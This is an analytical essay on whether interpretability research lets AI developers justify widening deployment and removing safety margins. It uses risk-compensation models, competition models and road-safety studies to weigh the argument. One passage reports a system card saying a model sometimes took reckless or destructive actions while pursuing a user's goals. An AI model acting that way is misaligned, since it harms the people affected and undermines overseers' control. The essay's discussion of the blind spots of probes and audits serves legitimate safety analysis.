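# Does interpretability research help AI developers justify scaling? The safetywashing argument and its evidence

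## What the argument claims

Critics accuse some AI developers of safetywashing, which means presenting work or products as more useful for safety than they are. One version of the charge concerns interpretability, the research that explains or predicts a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Critics argue that as interpretability gets better at detecting some failures in AI models, developers gain a reason to drop precautions and build more capable systems, so total risk stays the same or rises.

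A release from June 2026 illustrates the argument. Earlier that year, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model to date, and had kept it from the general public. In June the company released a successor in two forms. Selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!*, while paying customers at large could use Claude Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with extra precautions. Anthropic announced that its assessment, which drew partly on interpretability, had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. In the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in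 pursuit of a user's goals.

A company that had withheld one model examined its successor, found little that was alarming, and widened access. Critics have this sequence in mind, but it does not show on its own that the assessment was the reason for widening access. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the decision to withhold Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, because the model could have given attackers unknown vulnerabilities in nearly all the world's software. A low rate of deception does not remove that danger.

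### The terms

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers work with these numbers. Most of this debate concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that aims to identify which components of the network carry out which computations. Methods that use a model's internals are called "white-box", and those that use only its inputs and outputs are called "black-box".

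A probe is one of the simplest white-box tools. To build one for deception, researchers run a model on texts labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations *h* at some layer. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. They compute the same score on new texts and flag any that score above a chosen threshold. What the probe can detect depends on the labelled texts, so it may miss kinds of deception that are absent from them.

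An alignment audit investigates whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours, usually before release. Auditors use a mix of methods. They run the model through test scenarios and may also read the reasoning it writes before answering, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. This monitoring is not interpretability in the strict sense, because the auditor reads the model's text and does not examine the computation behind it. An outsider who hears only that an audit found no problems therefore cannot tell how much of the reassurance came from interpretability.

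A safety margin here is any restraint that a developer keeps because a risk is uncertain, such as a delay, a limit on access, a rule that a human must approve certain actions, or a commitment to pause. Scaling means training more capable models, or deploying models more widely or with more autonomy. Removing a safety margin can itself be a form of scaling, since a developer that lifts a limit on access is deploying its model more widely.

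### Where the words come from

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in July 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies portray themselves as better for the environment than they are. His example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a small butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to misrepresent their projects as alignment work. He did not regard all such behavior as fraud. He thought the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up surely care about the environment.

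A later forum post, *Beware safety-washing*, described what safetywashing might look like. A company could choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, or build up a safety team and feature it in the media without giving it much power. The author, who disclaimed any expertise, listed several harms. People lose track of what matters, and some end up working for or funding companies they would otherwise avoid. A false sense of security leads people to do too little to reduce the risks. A company already considered safe also has less reason to do the work that would justify that reputation.

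The related term "align-washing" was applied to interpretability early on. In a private exchange in November 2022, later published, a friend asked Remmelt Ellen whether mechanistic interpretability would at least be helpful. Ellen answered that it would be for narrow AI. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad capabilities across many domains, he expected it to give engineers false confidence that they could detect misaligned effects, and to give the leaders of AI companies a marketing tool. His main reason was that interpretability researchers study the computation inside a network, whereas the harm that worried him comes from what its outputs do in the world and how those effects feed back on the systems over time. The friend thought this overconfident and saw nothing in Ellen's list of difficulties that ruled out interpretability having some value. That objection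 seems right, but the safetywashing argument does not depend on Ellen's strong premise, because it requires only that a tool catches some failures and misses others.

In a later letter to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, Ellen used "align-washing" more broadly. He worried that the companies would use their alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious, and so fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. This version of the charge does not single out interpretability, since any respected safety research would serve the purpose.

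In 2024, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors gave "safetywashing" a narrower academic meaning, using it for capability gains that researchers present as safety gains. In everyday use the word is still loosely defined, and people disagree about whether it implies intent to mislead. Some researchers see it as an attack on the motives of colleagues who sincerely care about risk. Others reply that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheme either, and that large commercial incentives can distort research through ordinary rationalisation.

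### Three claims under one name

Some of this disagreement persists because critics treat three claims as one, though each requires different evidence. The image claim is that safety work improves a developer's standing with regulators, recruits and the public. The margin claim is that developers use safety findings to justify removing safety margins. The capability claim is that safety work directly makes models more capable, regardless of later decisions about releasing them.

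All three claims appear in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum essay whose author admitted to erring towards overstatement. The essay warns of a false sense of control, because it is easy to feel that one understands a model after explaining a small part of it. It also discusses safety research that serves to legitimise capability research in the big laboratories, but concedes that this problem is not specific to interpretability. Its example of a direct gain in capability is induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. The essay says that understanding them had already allowed for better architectures.

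People who know the field disagree about how far the capability claim holds. In the discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy*, one commenter doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability for a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another was willing to bet that someone had, because Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had shaped how a great many people think about deep learning. Both are informed guesses, since influence is hard to trace. The dispute has little bearing on the margin claim, which could be true even if interpretability had never made any model more capable.

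The margin claim appeared most clearly in a debate about whether to build advanced AI at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that avoiding building dangerous machines was at least worth considering, while it remained unclear how dangerous they would be. In the discussion that followed, a commenter defended interpretability, arguing that if researchers could remove intentional deception from AI systems, people could work with far more capable systems without getting killed and use them to improve safety further. The commenter added that evidence of a real plot would persuade sceptics better than speculation could. Ellen replied that this was exactly the kind of thinking that worried him. He expected developers who heard that a method removes deception to use the statement to promote their models as safe and to remove whatever margin they could justify removing,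 rather than hold back to be on the safe side.

The two agreed more than it seemed. Both expected better detection to lead to work with more capable systems, but they disagreed about whether developers would know enough about the dangers still undetected for this to be a good trade.

The margin claim can hold even if everyone acts in good faith, with engineers who believe their results and executives who trust the engineers. A developer keeps a margin, such as a delay, because it is unsure of a risk. If a respected method then finds nothing wrong, shortening the delay may be consistent with the reason for having it. This can still go wrong in two ways. The developer may become more confident than the evidence warrants, because the method covers only some failures while the decision to release depends on all of them. Or its confidence may be justified, but it may use the gain in safety to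 take on a riskier system. Economists call this second pattern risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer.

### The chain from detection to risk

The margin claim breaks down into four steps:

1. A detection method improves.
2. The developer's estimate of risk falls.
3. The developer removes a safety margin for that reason.
4. Total risk ends no lower than before.

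For this argument, a method has improved if it finds more of the failures that auditors would otherwise miss. The best evidence would be that auditors with access to a model's internals find flaws, planted or real, that equally skilled auditors without that access overlook. They would also have to succeed on models other than those used to develop the method. If simply questioning the model works as well, that counts against any special role for interpretability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that some frontier developers have begun to supplement their alignment evaluations with interpretability techniques, but that it is unclear how much practical value these offer beyond simpler methods. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field's vocabulary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that some earlier attempts to use maps of a model's internals, for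 instance in lie detection, generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

Evidence that a method has not improved would not clear developers of the charge. If a developer wrongly believes that the method has improved, the later steps of the argument can still follow, and no real gain in detection offsets the lost safety margin.

Outsiders can partly see whether a developer's estimate of risk falls, because companies publish system cards and risk reports. An estimate that drops after an interpretability result, with the result among the stated reasons, would support this step of the argument. A larger drop than the method's coverage justified would be more worrying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, treats false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of the field. It describes a case where people believe a model is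 safe because researchers have analysed certain circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation), while the dangerous behaviour lies in parts of the model that nobody has examined.

Findings that leave the estimate unchanged, or raise it, count against the step. A better detector may well find more problems, which could raise the estimate. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to the models of June 2026, Anthropic referred to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This shows that a developer's stated confidence can fall, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability because incidents prompted the change.

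Most of the dispute is about whether the developer removed the margin because of a clean white-box result. Direct evidence would be a decision record in which a developer names such a result as a reason for releasing earlier, widening access or requiring less human approval. The evidence would be stronger if, in similar decisions, developers kept the margin where the result was missing or bad. This step of the argument fails if developers keep the margin despite clean audits, or if they drop it for another reason, such as pressure from a competitor or a new safeguard against the specific danger. The Mythos release is a poor example for critics here, because Anthropic had withheld the earlier model over its cyber capabilities and the public version of its successor came with added precautions.

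A company's stated reasons for a release may overstate or understate the role of interpretability. A company that has already decided to release a model for commercial reasons may cite an interpretability result because it is available, and would otherwise have cited a behavioural test. The result then doesn't change the decision, which is consistent with the image claim but doesn't support the margin claim. A result may also have reassured the people making the decision without appearing in the published explanation.

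Total risk is the hardest of the four to observe. Suppose a new method halves the chance that a dangerous flaw goes unnoticed in any one deployment. If the developer responds by doubling the number of equally dangerous deployments, the expected number of unnoticed flaws stays the same. If it increases deployments by only 50%, the expected number falls by a quarter, and the research has reduced risk even though the developer relaxed. Severity matters too, since a more capable model can do more damage with the same flaw. This step would be supported if serious failures that the old safety margin would have contained held steady or increased. Evidence that developers relax their precautions by less than the research improves safety, or that they use its findings to repair models or hold them back, would count against it.

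Comparing risk with its level "before" can also mislead, because AI capabilities are rising quickly for many reasons, and risk could grow from one year to the next even if interpretability only helped. A fairer comparison is with what the same developer would have done without the method. If it would have scaled just as fast with weaker detection, then interpretability made the outcome safer. The margin claim holds only if the lack of a good detector was holding the developer back.

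## Theory: when safer technology leads developers to take more risk

A developer need not be careless or dishonest to respond to better safety research by building something more dangerous. Developers accept some risk in return for more capable systems, and when research reduces that risk, they may choose to build a system more capable than they otherwise would have. In economics, Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. In theory, this response can cancel some, all, or more than all of the safety gain. The outcome depends on a few assumptions, which are easiest to see with a single developer.

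### One laboratory

A simple model of this case appears in *notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author uses AI as the running example but claims no knowledge of whether the effect is large or small there. In the model, people outside a laboratory first do an amount *S* of safety work. The laboratory then chooses a level of capability *C*, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe, which the author calls the probability of survival, is

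*P* = exp(−*C*/*S*).

At *C* = 0, the highest capability that poses no danger, survival is certain. Above that level, more capability lowers *P* and more safety work raises it.

If the system is safe, the laboratory's payoff is *C* + *k*. In a catastrophe it is zero. The constant *k* measures how much better the people at the laboratory consider life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory therefore maximises

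exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The laboratory adds capability as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so it stops at *C* = *S* − *k*, where the two are equal. If *S* is below *k*, the loss exceeds the gain from the start, so the laboratory chooses *C* = 0. The chance of survival is then *P* = 1 when *S* is no larger than *k*, and *P* = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)) when it is larger.

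For any positive *k*, that last expression falls as *S* grows, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table gives the results for *k* = 1. Its last two columns add an upper limit on capability, discussed below.

| *S* | *C*, no limit | *P*, no limit | *C*, limit of 4 | *P*, limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.45 |
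| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.90 |

*P* falls most at the start, when the laboratory goes from deploying nothing dangerous to deploying something dangerous. After that, it falls slowly towards 0.37.

The laboratory more than uses up the gain because it wants to raise *C* + *k* in proportion to *S*, and *k* stays at 1. If *S* doubles from 2 to 4, *C* + *k* also has to double from 2 to 4, so *C* triples from 1 to 3 and capability grows faster than safety. With *k* = 0, capability would exactly double and *P* would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would raise *P* only if the people at the laboratory considered life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

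The laboratory benefits by its own standards, as its expected payoff rises from 1 at *S* = 1 to 1.21 at *S* = 2 and 4.07 at *S* = 10. It gives up some chance of survival to gain capability, and safety work means it gives up less for each gain. People who value the capability less than the laboratory does, or who have more to lose, may be worse off. A commenter on the post doubted that laboratories and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they disagree mainly about how large the risk is. The author agreed that this could well be the bigger difference, but replied that compensation works in much the same way if the two sides' estimates of the risk differ proportionally.

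The result holds for the formula *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S* as well as for the exponential one. With *k* = 0, the chance of survival again stays fixed, this time at two thirds. In both versions, safety work lets the laboratory have more capability at the same risk, and the benefit of that work grows with the system's capability.

Some safety work instead reduces a fixed danger that comes with any deployment, regardless of capability. Suppose this danger multiplies the chance of survival by a factor *f*, which a new method raises. A laboratory that already deploys will still choose *C* = *S* − *k*, because *f* scales its payoff by the same proportion at every level of capability. The method then makes the world safer, and the laboratory doesn't offset the gain by taking more risk. But *f* also affects whether a laboratory deploys. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, deploying is worth 1.21 × *f* to the laboratory,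 and holding back is worth 1. At *f* = 0.75 it holds back. At *f* = 0.9 it deploys, and the chance of survival drops from 1 to 0.55. Raising *f* further to 1 increases that chance to only 0.61.

The post concludes that, other things being equal, it is better to greatly improve the safety of a moderately capable system that a laboratory was going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for a more capable system that it was holding back out of fear.

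The effect of safety work also depends on its timing. If a laboratory settles on a level of capability before others do the safety work, that work raises the chance of survival. In practice, laboratories respond to safety research after a delay, and the research lowers risk until they do. The delay also makes compensation hard to notice, because a researcher who sees no faster deployment in the month after publishing a paper has learned little about its effect over several years.

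### A limit on capability

In the basic model, the laboratory can always get more out of a safe system by making it more capable. A real developer faces costs and technical limits, so at any given time it would stop at some level of capability even if safety were no concern. In the last two columns of the table, that level is 4. The laboratory reaches it when *S* = 5, where *P* is at its lowest, 0.45. Beyond that point, more safety work no longer leads the laboratory to add capability, so *P* rises to 0.67 at *S* = 10 and 0.90 at *S* = 40. *P* does not return to 0.61, its value at *S* = 2, until *S* = 8.

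Aviation seems to have followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Safer aircraft brought more flights and therefore more accidents. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly lowered the risk per flight, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

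The post's author thinks that a sharp limit is unrealistic and that a developer close to its limit would still respond a little. In general, compensation is strongest where fear of an accident makes people do much less than they otherwise would. The author expects safety work to backfire there if *k* is positive. In most fields, the author expects a partial offset, because people are often closer to the limit and respond late.

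### When the laboratory misjudges its safety

In the calculations so far, the laboratory knows how much safety work has achieved. Critics of interpretability often have in mind a developer that overestimates what its methods can do. If the laboratory believes *S* is twice its true value, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. At *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, it picks a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22.

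If research had really doubled *S* from 2 to 4, the laboratory would also have picked a capability of 3, but the chance of survival would have been 0.47. An outsider would see the same system and hear the same justification whether the progress was real or imaginary. In this example, matters become worse than before even when the progress in safety is real, and much worse when it is imaginary.

Underestimating *S* makes survival more likely. If *S* is 5 and the laboratory believes it to be 2.5, it picks a capability of 1.5 instead of 4, and the chance of survival is 0.74 instead of 0.45. The author therefore sees some merit in safety work that is more effective than people think. A commenter applied the same reasoning to safetywashing, arguing that when people greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, it is worth correcting them, because the project may otherwise do more harm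 than good.

### Competition

Competition gives a laboratory another reason to use a gain in safety to pursue more capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In addition, much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of such a competition. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical scenario and asks readers to explain the outcome. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems, or make them act according to our values, with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

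The model starts with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But each company can also move along the new curve, accepting more risk in exchange for performance that helps it beat its rivals. When all of them do so, competition can wipe out the whole benefit.

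There is an exception at what the group calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary cannot respond to safer technology by increasing performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies already operate at the boundary. If companies are somewhat cautious, small improvements may make them less cautious, and only large ones are sure to make the outcome safer. The group adds that if a safety improvement also helps researchers push the boundary outwards, companies will again offset some of the safety gain by increasing performance.

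In this model, total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers that result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding who wins the competition. The one-laboratory model produces higher total risk so easily partly because its formula also assumes that safety work helps however capable the system becomes. Interpretability methods may well fail to meet that condition. A tool that works on today's models but fails on their successors gives a well-informed developer little reason to go further, though it does give a reason to a developer that expects the tool to keep working.

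A related model treats safety as something that developers buy. In it, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set it out, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ),

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is the performance of its system and *A* is how productive its safety spending is. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax", or how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Performance itself grows as computing power to the exponent β. If α and β are both one half, a developer that quadruples both kinds of spending doubles its odds of avoiding disaster when θ is 0, and halves them when θ is 2. For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever θ exceeds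 α/β.

In this model, interpretability could make safety spending more productive or lower the safety tax. It could also change developers' beliefs without doing either. A developer that overestimates *A* thinks safety costs less than it does, and so sees less need to spend on it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the most detailed numbers. In its model, three laboratories move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so when progress is slower, the laboratories know more about safety by the time they reach each new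 level of capability.

In Gan's baseline, the laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. He took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustrative scenario. He then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. In the model, however, they speed up, putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

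Competing laboratories in Gan's model take more risk as technology gets safer, but this offsets only part of the benefit. In one comparison, better safety research makes them slow down. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the laboratories race as fast as the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%. They move more slowly in the baseline because a month of delay teaches them enough to be worth the wait. The one-laboratory model can't show this effect because outsiders finish the safety work before the laboratory moves. Interpretability could resemble either case. A developer has a reason to wait if a tool requires months of study on each new AI model, but not if it produces results in an afternoon.

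Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop. In the model, audits can reduce risk, but each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. The calibration is limited for this question because it holds the laboratories' safety spending fixed, except where Gan changes it by hand, and leaves out losses to anyone else. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. If that is right, safety research that reduced a high risk to a low one could make an indefinite race possible.

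Competition can also favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its system and bear costs when the system causes accidents. In this model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Industry profit doesn't include harm to the public, so the investment could still be too low for society. The safetywashing argument is also about AI developers, while the competing firms in this model are a developer's customers.

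### The dangerous valley

In the first model, the laboratory adjusts capability by degrees, but many real decisions are closer to yes or no. For these decisions, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley". If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will not deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very safe, the developer deploys it and society has little to fear. The valley is the range in between, where deployment is worth the risk to the developer but not to everyone else.

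An example with invented numbers shows how the valley arises. Suppose that deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society, and that in a catastrophe the developer would lose 100 and society 1,000. The developer will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains on average only if it is below 2%, and the valley is the range in between. If safety work reduces the chance from 15% to 5%, the developer deploys when it otherwise would not have, and society has a net expected loss of 30. If the work reduces the chance to 1%, whether from 15% or from 5%, society gains on average from deployment.

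The valley exists even when the developer judges the risk correctly, because it comes from the gap between what the developer would lose and what everyone would lose. Better measurement does not close that gap. Guest and colleagues suggest closing it with rules, such as requiring a licence to deploy risky models. They treat false confidence as a separate problem, with remedies including external auditors and the ability to withdraw or restrict a model after release. They also note that regulators can face the same valley, and that it can arise before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training.

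They expect that institutions can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall, and they do not see the problems as a reason to stop.

### Whether developers are holding back

All of these mechanisms require a developer that would do more if it were less afraid. A commenter under *notes on risk compensation* called this condition "meaningful restraint". The commenter did not think that AI developers were holding back much, and found it plausible that they never would. In that case, developers are already going as fast as they can, so safety work removes no restraint and is "purely good in the straightforward way".

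The author largely agreed that safety concerns were not currently keeping developers far below their limit, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But the author thought there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits and carried large risks.

This seems to me the main crux of the theory, and it is an empirical one.

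At least one developer has since held back out of caution. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because of deception.

The commenter also considered the case where developers do hold back. The greatest danger then comes from the least worried developer, which will press ahead while the others wait. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. On this view, safety research can be valuable exactly when compensation is strongest. The argument works only if the research informs developers accurately, and a method that reassures the least worried developer would increase the danger.

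The models also assume that a developer weighs safety against usefulness consistently. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, this assumption fits a reasonable developer in a hurry, but fits poorly when political feasibility decides which precautions a company takes. A company that keeps a precaution to satisfy a regulator or the public will drop it once they are satisfied. The effect of an interpretability result then depends on how convincing it sounds, which may have little to do with how much risk it rules out.

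### Detection and the default decision

Most of these models concern work that makes a system safer, which interpretability mostly does not do. Guest and colleagues distinguish technical work that directly makes systems more aligned from work that might stop people deploying misaligned ones, and they put mechanistic interpretability and safety evaluations in the second group. *Notes on risk compensation* likewise recommends evaluations as an alternative to safety work when a decision-maker underestimates the risk.

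In the one-laboratory model, a detection method changes the laboratory's belief about *S* but not *S* itself. When the laboratory that believed *S* was 4 learns that it is 2, it cuts its capability from 3 to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 0.22 to 0.61. But the same method lowers the chance of survival from 1 to 0.61 if the laboratory believed *S* was 1, because it was deploying nothing dangerous and now deploys after learning that *S* is 2.

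Whether a test restrains a developer or permits more risk therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the test can only restrain it, because the decision changes only if the test finds a problem. If the developer would have held the model back, the test can only permit release, which happens when it finds nothing.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and that a test finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. A developer that releases models by default would release 20 flawed models without the test and 10 with it. A developer that holds models back by default would release none without the test. If it treats a clean result as permission to release, it would release 90 models, 10 of them flawed. Whether the test reduces or increases flawed releases therefore depends on what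 the developer would have done without it.

The default depends on how much risk the developer tolerates. A developer that accepts a 25% chance of a flaw will release its models untested. One that accepts only 5% will hold them back even after a clean result, because one in nine of the models that pass is still flawed. One that accepts 15% will release only the models that pass. If the test found less than about 29% of the flaws, this last developer would hold back every model. If it found 30%, the developer would release the models that passed, including 14 flawed ones for every 100 tested. At 90%, that number would fall to 2. As in the dangerous valley, the most harmful method is one just good enough for the developer to act on.

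Holding back also has a downside, since 80 of those 100 models were harmless and might have been useful. A developer, or society, could reasonably accept some flawed releases in exchange for those benefits. The margin claim concerns only whether risk goes up.

Prevention does not depend on the default in the same way. A training technique that removes a tendency to deceive makes the model safer whether or not anyone examines it. It also encourages risk compensation, because it makes a more capable model worth the risk. Detection can lead to prevention when developers use what they find to repair the model.

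A company can have different defaults for different decisions. It may release new models on schedule unless an audit finds something serious, but require human approval for certain actions until it has evidence that the model can be trusted. A clean audit leaves the release schedule unchanged but may lead the company to drop the approval requirement. If the effect that critics describe exists, it should therefore appear when a developer lifts a pause, widens restricted access or lets a model act without approval, rather than in routine releases.

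## Studies of how people respond to added safety

Economists have looked for risk compensation mainly on the roads, where governments have required safer cars and recorded traffic deaths afterward. In the mid to late 1960s, the United States required several safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included a seat belt for everyone in the car, a second braking system in case the first failed, padding on the dashboard, a windshield that was harder to break through, and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash.

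### Safer cars

Sam Peltzman studied the effects of these rules. His most confident finding, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Randall Kroszner explains in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that Peltzman found some evidence that fewer drivers died, but cars killed more pedestrians and cyclists, so the total stayed the same. Peltzman's longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), concluded more cautiously that drivers seemed to be taking somewhat more risk.

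Seat belts have no direct effect on pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise as cars become safer for their occupants, worse driving is a likely cause.

Other researchers soon disputed the finding. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to estimate that about 37,000 more people would have died in those years without the federal standards. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had reported. Better brakes may explain part of that, so the result does not prove that people drove as carefully as before, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that riskier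 driving fully offset the standards' benefits.

Later estimates vary. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety gains from engineering appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, came closer to Peltzman's result. Their estimate was imprecise, but they judged the offset large enough to matter and expected compulsory seat belts combined with higher speed limits to save few lives overall.

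Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on how many people in each state wore belts. It found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, although by much less than the federal road safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers take more risks. A 2023 replication by Anderson and colleagues linked the stricter kind of belt law to 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. FORRT records the replication as successful in its entry on the 2003 paper.

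The studies above all compare groups of vehicles or whole states, but *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) tracks 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which prevent skidding. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy both devices, so a simple comparison would credit the equipment with preventing accidents that its owners would have avoided anyway. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

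That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 16 of the 646 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. Government engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by about 20%, and no more than a third of the sampled vehicles had one. Even if airbags had worked as expected, they would have prevented serious injury in only about one of these accidents, too few for a statistical test to detect. Winston and colleagues also had no data on driving speed, so they inferred faster driving from the lack of a measured benefit.

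Researchers still disagree about what the evidence as a whole shows. Winston and colleagues write that most earlier tests had found some offset, but they also cite O'Neill and Williams, who claimed in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted the idea. Kroszner writes that Peltzman accepted criticisms of his data, and that seat belts did save lives, though riskier driving cancelled part of the benefit. A partial offset fits most of the evidence on ordinary drivers, although the offset in some good studies can't be distinguished from zero.

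### Racing drivers

Road data are hard to interpret because weather, traffic, alcohol and police enforcement all change along with the cars. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, avoids many of these problems. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he and Nesbit could watch the same drivers on the same tracks, in the same weather, as their cars became safer.

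Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, reported strong support for the idea that drivers offset added safety by driving more recklessly. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) gives the size of the effect in races between 1972 and 1993. When cars became 10% safer, reckless driving rose by about 2%, but injuries did not increase. The same pattern appeared among five drivers with long careers, so a changing mix of drivers is unlikely to have caused it.

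A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), he found that a 10% gain in safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8%. A head and neck restraint, softer track walls and a redesigned car together led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles.

These figures imply that more reckless driving offset less than half of the safety gain. Suppose a 10% safer car makes each accident 10% less likely to injure the driver, and accidents rise in proportion to recklessness. Driver injuries then fall by about 8% if there are 2% more accidents, and by 6 to 7% if there are 3.8% more. The drivers are still better off, but people near the track may not be. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews after NASCAR introduced a major safety rule.

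*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* found a full offset in Formula One, estimating that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

### When the offset is large

Racing drivers seem to respond more to added safety than commuters do, and one likely reason is that they gain more from taking risks. Squeezing through a narrow gap may win a racing driver the race but saves a commuter only a few seconds. This fits the formal models, in which people with little more to gain from danger cannot offset much of the added safety.

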